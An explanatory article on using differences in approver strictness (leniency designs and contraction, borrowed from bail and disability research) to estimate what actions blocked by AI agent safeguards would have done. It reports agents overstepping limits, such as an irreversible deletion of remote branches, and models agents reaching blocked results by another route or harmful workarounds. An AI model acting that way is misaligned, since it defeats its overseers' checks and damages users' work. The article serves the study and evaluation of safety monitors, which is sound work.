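# Using differences in approver strictness to estimate what blocked AI agent actions would have done

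## Why is the outcome of a blocked action unknown?

An AI agent is software in which a language model pursues a task by taking actions on a computer, such as running commands, editing files or sending data to other services. Each action is a tool call, an instruction that the model writes and the surrounding software executes. A tool call can delete a database or publish a password, so most agent products check at least some of them before they run. The approver is the person, second language model or fixed set of rules that determines whether a proposed action runs.

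Blocking an action prevents its consequences, so nobody learns what they would have been. A company can look up what followed each action its safeguard allowed, but without the same information for blocked actions, it cannot directly tell whether the safeguard stops disasters or mostly stops harmless work. Economists face the same problem when they study bail judges and disability examiners, and they have worked around it by using differences in leniency between decision-makers. Applying these methods to AI agents is mostly a proposal so far.

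### From command to decision

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 post about the company's coding agent, includes a case adapted from an internal incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches, which are parallel versions of a code base, can exist both on a developer's machine and on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local copies, and the deletion was irreversible.

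With manual approval, which was still Claude Code's default when Anthropic published that post, the software shows the user such a command in an approval prompt, and the user accepts or rejects it. Auto mode replaces the user with an automated approver. File reads and searches run at once because they cannot change anything, and so do edits inside the project folder because version control makes them easy to review. Everything else, including the branch deletion, goes to a classifier built on another of Anthropic's models. A fast filter, tuned to err towards blocking, gives only a yes or no, and a slower pass with written reasoning re-examines whatever the filter flagged. If the classifier still blocks the action, the agent receives a refusal and a reason.

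Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies more on a sandbox, which limits the folders the agent can write to and whether it can reach the network. The agent must request approval only for actions that go beyond these limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes how a separate reviewer agent can answer these requests in the user's place. Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, combines a list of trusted actions, a sandbox and a classifier, and also offers a "Run Everything" mode with no approver.

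An automated approver's strictness depends on its safeguard configuration, which consists of its threshold, prompt, rules and version. Anthropic's classifier, for example, has a fixed prompt with slots where users can define what counts as trusted, which categories to block and which exceptions to permit. Two teams can therefore run the same product with quite different strictness.

### How often approvers say yes

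An approver's leniency is the share of the actions assigned to it that it allows. People who answer permission prompts are very lenient. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, gives 97%. But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, and Anthropic takes this contrast as a sign that many users click through permission prompts by reflex.

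Other evidence makes that reading plausible. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of practitioners' permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. Reading prompts closely would not always help either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts display commands rather than their effects on files, so a user who approves a routine-looking script authorises whatever code it contains.

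Still, the plan figure is weaker evidence of inattention than it looks, because a user can reject a plan for being clumsy or solving the wrong problem without thinking it dangerous. Some commands are rejected for similar reasons. Developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues also stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task or changed more than they had requested.

Automated approvers also allow most of the actions they review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports a 99.1% approval rate within OpenAI for requests to leave the Codex sandbox. Cursor has said its classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews.

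| Source | Approver | What the approver decides on | Share allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | User | Permission prompts | 93% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | User | Permission prompts | 97% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | User | Proposed plans | 61% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, April 2026 | Reviewer agent | Requests to leave the sandbox | 99.1% |
| Cursor | Classifier | Actions that reach the classifier | about 96% |

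Approval rates are a poor way to rank these approvers by strictness, because each rate depends on which actions reach the approver. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to review, where the reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. Those seven denials give an approval rate of 99.0% for reviewed actions or 99.93% for all actions. Sandboxing alone cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, and Cursor found that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. If a sandbox mostly removes easy cases, the approval rate for the remaining prompts should fall even when users are as careful as before.

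Some sessions have no approver. In Anthropic's August figures, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permissions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an account of an Anthropic usage study, reports that new Claude Code users fully auto-approve about 20% of sessions.

### What the records contain

Some notation makes the gap exact. Let D = 1 if an action runs and D = 0 if the approver blocks it. Let Y\* stand for harm if executed: Y\* = 1 if the action would cause harm when run, and Y\* = 0 if it would not. Y\* has a value for every proposed action, including those that never run. What the data contain is only the product

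Y = D × Y\*.

For an allowed action, Y equals Y\*, as long as somebody notices and records any harm. For a blocked action, Y is zero whatever Y\* was. For example, Y is zero whether the approver blocks the deletion of an abandoned branch or of a colleague's unfinished work. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) set up the problem the same way, with Z in place of D, and warn that accuracy figures computed from observed outcomes alone can misrepresent true performance.

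The term "selective labels" comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), which uses bail as its main example. When a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court learns whether they return for their hearing, but it can't learn whether a detained defendant would have returned. The outcome, or label, exists only for the cases the judge selected for release, and judges do not select at random.

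Missing labels hinder some comparisons more than others. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a microlending company on whether software could replace its loan officers. Repayment records showed whether the software would have been right to refuse loans that officers had granted, but no such records existed for loans that officers had refused and the software would have granted. (D'Amour codes the permissive decision as 0, the reverse of the convention here.) The same asymmetry should hold for agents. A developer can test a stricter safeguard configuration on past actions by counting how many of the additional actions it would block did cause harm, but a looser configuration would allow previously blocked actions, whose outcomes are unknown.

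### Why the allowed actions are a poor guide

The harm rate among allowed actions can be applied to blocked ones only if the approver's choices are unrelated to harm, and such an approver would be of no use as a safeguard.

Suppose agents propose deleting remote branches 1,000 times. The log records each command and the approver's decision, and the commands all look alike. The approver also knows whether the user had named the branches to delete.

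| What the approver knew | Allowed | Harmful among allowed | Blocked | Harmful if executed among blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User had named the branches | 900 | 18 (2%) | 50 | 1 (2%) |
| User had not named them | 30 | 12 (40%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| All actions, as the log groups them | 930 | 30 (3.2%) | 70 | 9 (12.9%) |

An analyst with only the log can fill in the bottom row up to the 70 blocked actions, but has to estimate how many of those would have been harmful. Applying the 3.2% harm rate of the allowed actions gives about two, while the true number is nine. Within each of the upper rows, allowed and blocked actions are equally likely to be harmful, so the whole error arises because unnamed branches make up 20 of the 70 blocked deletions but only 30 of the 930 allowed ones. An analyst who also had a record of what the approver knew could calculate the right answer as 2% of 50 plus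 40% of 20.

There is also no rule of thumb for correcting the error. An approver who blocks long, alarming commands and approves short ones could produce the same log without blocking anything harmful. Based on the log alone, anywhere from 0 to 70 of the blocked actions could have been harmful, so the harm rate for all 1,000 actions could be anywhere from 3% to 10%. The same shortcut is tempting in lending. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent how accurate a credit algorithm is for all applicants.

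Better logging would reduce the problem. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that ordinary security logs record that a process started or a file changed, but not what the user intended. Codex can also export the user's prompts, the approval decisions and the tool results. Even these logs can't include what the user knew but never typed. D'Amour calls such unrecorded considerations "intangibles" but notes that an automated system's inputs are usually known. Anthropic's classifier, as described in March, received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, all of which a developer could in principle store.

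Even when the complete inputs are recorded, a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input leaves no allowed action with an identical input to compare with a blocked one. Liu and colleagues need two assumptions to recover the missing outcomes from recorded attributes. The first is that the records capture whatever links the selection to the outcome, which is doubtful with human approvers. The second is that every kind of case has some chance of being observed, which is false with a consistent classifier.

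### Error rates do not fill the gap

Developers publish safety figures for their approvers, but these figures rely on substitutes for the missing outcomes. In Anthropic's March tests, the full classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions labeled dangerous, which came from sessions where an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards. For the denied actions, the label records a person's judgment rather than an observed result. Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases because OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few dangerous ones, and they report that the reviewer denied 90.3% of the cases that imitate an overeager agent. For its August post, Anthropic had a vendor plant one clearly dangerous command in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions. The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

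Planting commands is a sound way to measure the share of dangerous actions an approver stops, since the designers know Y\* in advance. Calculating the share of real blocks that stopped something dangerous also requires knowing how common dangerous actions are among all proposed actions. In Anthropic's March figures, the classifier caught 83% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of benign ones. At those rates, about 17% of blocks are justified if one proposed action in 1,000 is dangerous, and about 68% are justified if one in 100 is. Determining which estimate is closer requires the harm rate among all proposed actions, including the blocked ones.

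### Harm if executed and harm prevented

So far the unknown has been how often blocked actions would have caused harm had they run, or P(Y\* = 1 | D = 0). People easily confuse this with how much blocking changed the total harm in the session, which a safety team may care about more.

D'Amour notes that the outcome of a refused loan is fixed and known, since an applicant who never receives the money cannot default on it. The outcome of an agent's session after a block is not fixed, because the agent usually carries on, and what it does next can be safer than the blocked action, equally harmful or worse.

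In the invented example, nine of the 70 blocked deletions would have caused harm. Suppose that in four of those nine cases the agent deletes the same branches by another route, and that in three of the other 61 cases the block leads it to a workaround that does damage. If every action had run, there would have been 39 harmful events. With the approver in place there are 37, of which 30 come from allowed actions, four from deletions by another route and three from workarounds. The share of blocked deletions that would have caused harm if executed is still 12.9%, while the approver has prevented a net two harmful events in 1,000 proposed actions.

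In one published session-level comparison, Anthropic re-graded sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison covers total harm, including harm from detours, so it bears on harm prevented, but it doesn't estimate what the blocked actions would have done. It is also hard to tell whether the mode caused the difference, because users chose their own mode at the time, and those who chose auto mode may have had different tasks and habits from those who kept manual approval. Separating the approver's effect from those differences requires similar actions that reach approvers of different strictness for reasons unrelated to the actions.

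## How do differences in approver strictness reveal what blocked actions would have done?

If two approvers review similar actions and one allows more of them, the stricter approver would have blocked the extra actions, so any extra harm on the lenient approver's side must have come from those actions. Dividing the number of extra harms by the number of extra actions therefore shows how often blocking those actions would have prevented harm, even though nobody saw what the blocked actions would have done.

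Economists call this kind of study a leniency design. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár explain in *Leniency Designs* (2026) that it relies on two common features of expert decisions. Experts disagree systematically about close calls, and chance often determines which expert gets a case. Most leniency designs so far have studied courts, benefit offices and similar institutions, where researchers usually want to know how a decision affects the person it concerns.

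### Judges and disability examiners

In an early example from 2006, Jeffrey Kling used the random assignment of cases to harsher and milder judges to estimate how the length of a prison sentence affects later work and earnings. The judge served as an instrumental variable, which is something that shifts a decision, is unrelated to the nature of the case, and affects the outcome only through that decision.

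Kling had 52 judges and treated each as a separate instrument. According to *Judge leniency IV designs*, a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, later researchers tended to use a single measure instead, the share of other cases in which each judge had been generous. A 2014 study of Norwegian disability appeals did this and found that a generous judge, at the 90th percentile, allowed 22% of appeals, compared with 9% for a strict judge at the 10th. Other researchers have since applied the design to patent examiners and to ambulance companies, which differ in the hospitals they favor.

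*The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2018) uses bail judges to study what happens to people jailed before trial. Comparing detained defendants with released ones would mislead, since judges may well detain the people most likely to be convicted anyway. The study covered more than 420,000 defendants in Philadelphia and Miami. Judges detained over a third of defendants in Philadelphia and about two-thirds in Miami, so the useful comparison is between judges in the same city.

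This method can work without assigning judges by lottery. In Philadelphia, one of six magistrates sets bail on a rotating schedule, so a defendant's magistrate depends on the time of the hearing (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2023, *Canonical Research Designs VI*). But some types of cases are more common at certain times. Hearings after drunk-driving arrests, for example, tend to fall on evenings and weekends, when certain judges may be more likely to work. Dobbie and colleagues therefore adjusted for the time and day before measuring each judge's leniency. Development Impact estimates that after such adjustments, the choice of decision-maker in many studies changes a person's chance of the treatment by only about 5 to 10 percentage points.

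The American Economic Association's *Guilty until proven innocent* (2018) summarizes the main result, which is that pretrial release lowered the probability of a guilty finding by 14 percentage points. This was largely because release made defendants 10.8 points less likely to plead guilty. Dobbie and colleagues found that detention had no net effect on future crime but reduced employment by nearly 10 percentage points. Dobbie and Yang (2021) describe these as effects on "marginal" defendants, meaning those on whom judges disagree. Defendants whom every judge would release or every judge would detain do not affect the estimate.

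The disability study is larger and shows the arithmetic more clearly. In *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013) studied how much more people on US disability insurance would work without it, using about 2.2 million applications from 2005 and 2006 decided by some 8,700 examiners. In most offices, a computer program gave each new application to the next available examiner. There were exceptions for terminal illness and, in some offices, for new examiners training on particular types of impairment. Both appear in the data, so the researchers could adjust for them.

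Examiners allowed 36% of applications on average, but individual examiners' rates ranged from 17% at the 1st percentile to 64% at the 99th. Part of this spread reflected differences in their cases, and adjusting for those differences reduced the standard deviation of leniency from 10 percentage points to 6.

Among the 2006 decisions, moving an applicant to an examiner who was 10 points more lenient raised the applicant's chance of eventually receiving benefits by 2.43 percentage points. The increase was less than 10 points because many applicants won on appeal after an initial denial. The move also lowered the chance of being in work two years later by 0.69 points. If the examiner affected work only through benefits, that whole drop must come from the 2.43% of applicants whose benefits depended on the move. Dividing 0.69 by 2.43 gives a 28-point fall in employment among those applicants.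 Directly comparing people with and without benefits gives 34 or 35 points, which overstates the effect because the two groups differed in other ways.

Maestas and colleagues estimate that 23% of applicants were marginal, meaning that their eventual result depended on which examiner in their office handled the case. Excluding the strictest and most lenient 1% of examiners lowers that share to just under 11%. Whether a case is marginal therefore depends partly on which decision-makers are compared, and the same must be true of agent actions.

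### A court study closer to the agent problem

Unlike agent logs, bail and disability data include an outcome whichever way the decision went. A detained defendant still gets a verdict, and a rejected disability applicant still either works or doesn't.

In *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018) studied misconduct before trial, such as missing a hearing, which defendants in jail have no opportunity to commit. They used judges' release tendencies to estimate how often marginal defendants would commit misconduct if released, separately for white and Black defendants. If judges held both groups to the same standard, the two rates should match. They found a higher rate among marginal white defendants and concluded that judges in Miami and Philadelphia were biased against Black defendants.

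For AI agents, permission to run takes the place of release and harm takes the place of misconduct, so the quantity that Arnold and colleagues estimated becomes the harm rate of marginal actions. Their numbers don't carry over to agents, and their method does only if its assumptions hold there.

### Two approvers and 20,000 actions

Suppose a company randomly assigns each of 20,000 similar agent actions to one of two approvers. Approver A is strict and approver B is lenient. The numbers are invented.

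| | Approver A | Approver B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions assigned | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Actions allowed | 9,000 (90%) | 9,700 (97%) | 700 |
| Actions blocked | 1,000 | 300 | −700 |
| Harms from allowed actions | 25 | 60 | 35 |

Approver B allowed 700 more actions than approver A, and the actions B allowed caused 35 more harms. If B would allow everything A would allow, those 35 harms came from the 700 marginal actions, which B allows and A blocks. Their harm rate is 35 / 700, or 5%.

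An analyst needs both logs to learn that one in 20 of A's extra blocks would have stopped a harm. With A's log alone, A's extra strictness would have looked like an almost pure nuisance, because A's allowed actions caused harm 0.28% of the time, and at that rate only about two of 700 similar-looking actions would have been harmful.

The 5% applies only to the roughly 700 of A's 1,000 blocked actions that B would have allowed. Comparing A with B can't show what the other 300 or so would have done, because both approvers would block them.

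The calculation can show what kinds of actions were marginal, though not which of B's 9,700 allowed actions they were. Suppose 1,000 of the actions assigned to each approver are branch deletions, of which A allows 620 and B allows 900. Then 280 of the 700 marginal actions are deletions, or 40%, although deletions make up only 10% of all actions. Maestas and colleagues used the same reasoning to find that marginal applicants were 43% more likely than the average applicant to have a mental disorder. A safety team could use it to learn what kinds of actions A blocks that B would allow.

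If A is a classifier and the company has stored its inputs, a more direct method is to run A on the actions that B allowed, find the ones A would have blocked, and count the harms they caused. Comparing totals is most useful for approvers that nobody can rerun on old cases, especially people.

### Deriving the estimate

Let p stand for an approver's leniency, and let H be the share of all actions assigned to the approver that ran and caused harm. The denominator of H includes blocked actions. In the example, H is 25 / 10,000 = 0.25% for A and 60 / 10,000 = 0.60% for B. The estimate is

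harm rate of marginal actions = [H(B) − H(A)] / [p(B) − p(A)] = (0.60% − 0.25%) / (97% − 90%) = 5%.

A and B would each either approve or block any given action. Only one of them actually decides, but the two decisions they would make sort the actions into four groups.

| Group | Actions per 10,000 | Harms if A reviews them | Harms if B reviews them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both approvers allow | 9,000 | 25 | 25 |
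| Only B allows (marginal) | 700 | 0 | 35 |
| Neither allows | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A allows (defiers) | 0, by assumption | – | – |

A's harms come entirely from actions that both approvers allow:

H(A) = P(both allow, Y\* = 1).

B's harms come from the same kind of action and from marginal ones:

H(B) = P(both allow, Y\* = 1) + P(marginal, Y\* = 1).

Subtracting removes the shared term and leaves P(marginal, Y\* = 1), the share of all actions that are both marginal and harmful. The same subtraction for leniency leaves P(marginal), the share of all actions that are marginal. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives

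P(marginal, Y\* = 1) / P(marginal) = P(Y\* = 1 | marginal).

This is the probability that a marginal action would cause harm if executed.

The analyst does not need to know why either approver made a decision, which is the main advantage over methods based on recorded attributes. In the earlier branch-deletion example, random assignment would give A and B the same proportions of named and unnamed branches, so the missing information would affect both logs equally.

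The approvers also don't have to be good at recognizing danger. Even if neither A nor B could recognize it at all, the formula would still give the correct harm rate for the actions they disagree on, as long as they differed in strictness. That rate would be no higher than the rate for actions in general.

### What each assumption does

Random assignment makes the shared term cancel. For the estimate to be right, the 9,000 or so actions that both approvers would allow must be equally risky in the two logs, and the marginal group must be equally large. Because the shared group is so large, even a small difference in its risk can distort the estimate. Suppose B happened to receive slightly riskier work, and the shared actions caused 30 harms in B's log instead of 25. Then only 30 of B's 60 harms came from marginal actions, so the true marginal rate was 30 / 700, or 4.3%, but the analyst would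 still calculate 5%. Five extra harms among 9,000 actions, too few to notice by reading the logs, would inflate the estimate by a sixth. Whether actions are assigned in a way that rules this out has to be checked for each agent product.

The method assumes there are no defiers, so the fourth group, actions that A would allow and B would block, is empty. Economists call this assumption monotonicity. For bail judges, it means that a lenient judge would release every defendant whom a strict judge would release. If A allowed some actions that B blocked, their harms would be subtracted from the numerator and their number from the denominator. The result could then be higher or lower than the harm rate of the marginal actions.

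The exclusion restriction says that the approver affects the outcome only by allowing or blocking the action. Because of this assumption, the same 25 harms appear in both columns of the table. Suppose B added a warning to every action it allowed, and some users then made a backup before the action ran. A few of the 25 harms would be missing from B's log, and the estimate for the marginal actions would be too low. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe a similar problem with patents, where an examiner who both advises a company and rules on its application could affect the company's later inventions through the advice.

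The approvers must also differ in leniency, since otherwise the denominator is zero. A small difference is almost as bad, because dividing by a very small number magnifies random variation in the number of harms.

### How this relates to treatment effects

The derivation is a special case of a result that Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist published in 1994, and which Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues use to interpret leniency designs. Let T be any outcome, T(1) its value if the decision-maker grants the treatment, and T(0) its value if not. Under the assumptions above, the difference in average outcomes between two decision-makers, divided by the difference in their leniency, equals

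E[T(1) − T(0) | marginal].

This is the local average treatment effect. "Local" refers to the marginal cases, which econometricians call compliers because their treatment depends on the leniency of whoever they are assigned to. The ratio recovers the average effect for the compliers alone, even if the treatment affects each case differently. The 28-point effect of disability benefits on employment is one such average.

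For agent actions, the treatment is permission to run and the outcome is harm that the action itself causes. A blocked action cannot cause harm, so T(0) is always zero. T(1) is then Y\*, and the treatment effect is the harm rate of marginal actions. Goldsmith-Pinkham presents a closely related identity that Imbens and Donald Rubin derived in 1997. If two decision-makers differ in the share of all their cases that were treated and had a given outcome, the difference equals the share of cases that are marginal and would have that outcome if treated. When the outcome is harm, this difference is the numerator H(B) − H(A).

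If the outcome is instead all the harm in a session, including harm from detours after a block, T(0) is no longer zero, and the basic ratio gives only the net effect of allowing an action instead of blocking it. A method Alberto Abadie published in 2002 estimates T(1) and T(0) separately. The analyst replaces the outcome with D × T, which counts only harm in sessions where the action ran, and the ratio then gives the average of T(1) for marginal actions. Using (1 − D) × T as the outcome and blocking as the treatment gives the average of T(0) for the same actions.

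Suppose each of the 20,000 actions belongs to a separate session, and that after 20 of A's blocks and 6 of B's, the agent tries something else and causes harm. For simplicity, assume also that when an action runs, nothing else in its session causes harm.

| Outcome counted | Approver A | Approver B | Rate for the 700 marginal actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in sessions where the action ran, D × T | 25 | 60 | 35 / 700 = 5% if allowed |
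| Harm in sessions where the approver blocked it, (1 − D) × T | 20 | 6 | 14 / 700 = 2% if blocked |
| All harm, T | 45 | 66 | 21 / 700 = 3% net effect |

A marginal action leads to harm 5% of the time if it runs, but the session still ends in harm 2% of the time if the approver blocks it. Blocking therefore prevents harm in a net 3% of cases, so the rate of harm if executed is two-thirds higher here than the rate of harm prevented.

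In most logs, D × T is much easier to measure than T. A team can check what each allowed action did to the files or services it touched, but harm after a block could appear anywhere in the rest of the session.

### From a single rate to a curve

With more than two approvers, an analyst can repeat the comparison at several levels of strictness. For example, the analyst could add approver C, who allows 80% of actions, and approver E, who allows 95%, and give each another 10,000 similar actions.

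| Approver | Leniency | Harms per 10,000 assigned | Additional actions allowed | Additional harms | Marginal harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 80% | 15 | – | – | – |
| A | 90% | 25 | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| E | 95% | 40 | 500 | 15 | 3% |
| B | 97% | 60 | 200 | 20 | 10% |

Each row compares an approver with the next stricter one. The 5% harm rate from comparing A with B is an average over two groups of actions, 500 with a harm rate of 3% and 200 with a rate of 10%.

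The marginal harm rate is the slope of the line between neighboring approvers on a graph of H against leniency. With enough approvers, the slopes form a curve of marginal harm, a version of what economists call the marginal treatment effect. If the curve slopes upward, approvers who become more lenient allow the safer actions first and the dangerous ones last. If it is flat, approvers differ in how much they block but can't tell the riskier disputed actions from the safer ones.

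The curve can help a company choose how strict to be. Suppose the company considers one harmful action as bad as 30 needless blocks. Moving from A to E lets through 15 more harmful actions, equivalent to 450 needless blocks, but avoids 485 needless blocks, so the move is slightly worthwhile. Moving from E to B lets through another 20 harmful actions, equivalent to 600 needless blocks, and avoids only 180, so the company should choose E. B's average harm rate of 0.62% per allowed action doesn't help with this decision, because thousands of routine actions dominate the average. If detours after blocks are common, the company should use the net effects on total harm instead.

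Researchers studying many decision-makers often report one pooled number. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe the standard estimate as the covariance of leniency with the outcome, divided by the covariance of leniency with the treatment. For the four approvers here, the estimate is 2.3%, a weighted average of the three marginal rates, with about 61% of the weight on the step from C to A, 32% on A to E, and 8% on E to B. A company that saw only this average might conclude that B's leniency was acceptable, even though the last 200 actions B allows are more than four times as dangerous as the average.

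Maestas and colleagues had enough examiners to look for this kind of variation in real decisions. Their average effect on employment was 28 points, but it ranged from zero for marginal applicants with the most severe impairments to 50 points for those with the least severe. Marginal applicants with less severe impairments get benefits only from lenient examiners, so the effect grows toward the lenient end of the scale. This is evidence that marginal cases can differ greatly, but it doesn't show which way a harm curve for agent actions would bend.

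Estimating a curve requires stronger assumptions and more data than comparing two approvers. Monotonicity must hold for every pair, so all the approvers must fall in one order, with each allowing everything that the stricter ones allow. Neighboring approvers also differ on fewer actions than the strictest and most lenient do, which leaves fewer harms to count at each step. An estimate for the 200 actions between E and B rests on a difference of 20 harms in 20,000 assigned actions. When there are many approvers with few cases each, even their order is uncertain, and researchers usually fit a smooth curve through all of them instead of comparing neighbors.

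The curve also stops at the most lenient approver. In the example, it rises from 1% to 10% as leniency approaches 97%. The remaining 3% of actions may be more dangerous still, but the comparison can't show this because no approver let any of them run.

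## How does contraction compare a new safeguard with existing approvers?

The two-approver estimate requires outcomes from both approvers. A new classifier has none because it has never decided whether an action runs. The company can replay old actions through it and count the harms it would have stopped, but that count is hard to interpret alone because any approver can stop more harm by blocking more. A useful test compares the new classifier (the candidate) with existing approvers at the same leniency.

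*The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a method called contraction for this comparison. The analyst starts with the cases allowed by the most lenient decision-maker, whose log has the smallest share of missing outcomes, and removes those the new safeguard rates as riskiest. Once the remaining set is as small as the set a stricter decision-maker would allow, the harms left in it show how the new safeguard would have done at that level of strictness.

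### The algorithm

Contraction requires a log that records who decided each case, what they decided, and what happened if they allowed it. It also requires the candidate safeguard's risk score for each allowed case and a target leniency r.

1. Find the most lenient decision-maker. Let N be the number of cases assigned to that person or system and M the number they allowed.
2. Rank the M allowed cases by the candidate's risk score, riskiest first.
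3. Remove the top (1 − r)N − (N − M) cases. The first term is the total number of blocks at leniency r, and the second is the number the lenient decision-maker has already made.
4. Count the harms among the remaining cases and divide by N.

The result estimates H, the share of all assigned cases that run and cause harm, for the candidate at leniency r.

Suppose approver F is more lenient than any approver in the earlier examples. F receives 10,000 actions and allows 9,900, which cause 90 harms. The company wants to compare the candidate with approver A, a person who allows 90% of actions and lets through 25 harms per 10,000 actions. Matching A's leniency requires 1,000 blocks. F has already blocked 100 actions, so the analyst removes the 900 allowed actions with the highest scores. If those 900 actions caused 75 of the 90 harms, 15 remain. The candidate's estimated harm rate is 15 / 10,000,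 or 0.15%, compared with 0.25% for A.

The same ranking gives an estimate for any leniency up to F's 99%. These invented figures extend the example to the other approvers.

| Target leniency | Actions removed from F's log | Harms removed | Harms remaining | Harms under the existing approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 200 | 28 | 62 | 60 (B) |
| 95% | 400 | 52 | 38 | 40 (E) |
| 90% | 900 | 75 | 15 | 25 (A) |
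| 80% | 1,900 | 80 | 10 | 15 (C) |

The candidate clearly beats A at 90% leniency but does no better than B at 97%, so a company that wants few interruptions would gain little from replacing B.

Contraction never predicts a missing outcome, so every harm in the table actually happened. As with the two-approver estimate, the analyst therefore doesn't need to know why F allowed the harmful actions.

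### The actions that the lenient approver blocked

Contraction's weak point is its untested assumption that the candidate would also block the 100 actions that F blocked. If the candidate would have allowed all 100, and all of them were harmful, there would be 115 harms instead of 15, and A would be far safer than the candidate.

These disagreements are likely to involve dangerous actions when F is a person. F might block a branch deletion because a colleague mentioned that morning they were still using the branch. A classifier that sees only the command and the user's messages could easily allow it.

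The possible error has a simple bound. Let u be the contraction estimate and k the number of F's blocked actions that the candidate would allow at the same score threshold. Then the candidate's true harm rate on F's caseload satisfies

u ≤ H(candidate) ≤ u + k / N.

The lower limit applies if none of the k actions would have caused harm, and the upper limit if all of them would have.

If the candidate is automated, the company can easily find k by running it on the stored inputs of the 100 blocked actions, using the threshold that separated the 900 removed actions from the rest. If the candidate would allow eight of them, its harms lie between 15 and 23, which is below A's 25 whatever those eight actions would have done. D'Amour calls a system "backtestable" if an analyst can apply it to old cases in this way. People are not backtestable, so a company could not count the disagreements for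 a new human reviewer.

With 30 disagreements, the range would be 15 to 45, which would no longer show whether the candidate does better than A. The candidate would do better if fewer than ten of those 30 actions were harmful. Whether that is plausible depends on how much more dangerous a blocked action can be than an allowed one that looks the same in the records. An analyst can assume a limit on that difference and check whether the candidate still does better.

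The company could also keep F and have the candidate review only the actions that F allows. An action would then run only if both approved it, so F's 100 blocks would stand and no disagreement could add harm. On these 10,000 actions, the 15 remaining harms would be the combined system's actual total, provided that the extra blocks didn't change what the agents tried next. This setup would require a second review of almost every action.

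### Random assignment without monotonicity

The candidate and F face the same 10,000 actions, so comparing them doesn't require random assignment. Comparing the candidate with A does, because A's 25 harms come from a different 10,000 actions. If F received mostly routine work, A might have let through only 12 harms on F's actions. The candidate's 15 harms would then be worse than A's result, even though they are 40% fewer than the 25 in A's log.

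Contraction doesn't require monotonicity, because it doesn't have to isolate the marginal actions. It compares the candidate's total harms on F's caseload with A's total harms on A's own caseload. Both totals remain correct even if A allows some actions that F would block.

Contraction does require the candidate to block everything that F blocks. This resembles monotonicity, but an analyst can check it when the candidate is automated, because both decisions are available for every action. The analyst can count the actions that F blocks and the candidate allows. Nobody can do this for two human approvers, because their decisions on the same action are never both observed, so any defiers go undetected.

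Contraction cannot evaluate a rule more lenient than F. At a target leniency of 99.5%, the number of actions to remove would be 50 − 100, or −50. The analyst would have to add back 50 actions that F blocked, and nobody knows what those would have done. Likewise, in a court where the most lenient judge releases half of all defendants, contraction can only assess rules that release half or fewer.

This limit should matter less for agents, because their published leniency figures are mostly above 90%, though the few actions beyond it may again be the most dangerous. Sessions without an approver would remove both the limit and the disagreements, since nothing in them is blocked. But users generally choose that mode themselves, so those sessions may contain different work from sessions with an approver.

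The estimate also depends on how many cases the most lenient approver handled, because every harm in it comes from that approver's log. If F had reviewed 500 actions instead of 10,000, there would be only four or five harms to rank. When there are many approvers who each handled few cases, the one who looks most lenient may just have received easy cases. Pooling several lenient approvers reduces both problems.

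### What contraction found in bail courts

*The Selective Labels Problem* applies contraction to real data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. These tests show that the method works with records from quite different institutions, but they can't fully confirm its accuracy because the outcomes of the refused cases are missing.

The same five researchers studied bail in more depth in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018). They trained an algorithm to predict what defendants would do if released. As with the microloans, missing outcomes were a problem only where the algorithm would release someone whom a judge had jailed. They therefore started with defendants whom lenient judges had released, used the algorithm to choose additional ones to jail, and compared the results with those of stricter judges.

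The best-known figures in "Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" come from a policy simulation, which suggests that the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without changing the jailing rate, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. A court could not have both at once. The figures also depend on more than contraction, because a policy for all defendants would release some people whom every available judge had jailed, and the simulation has to assume something about how they would behave.

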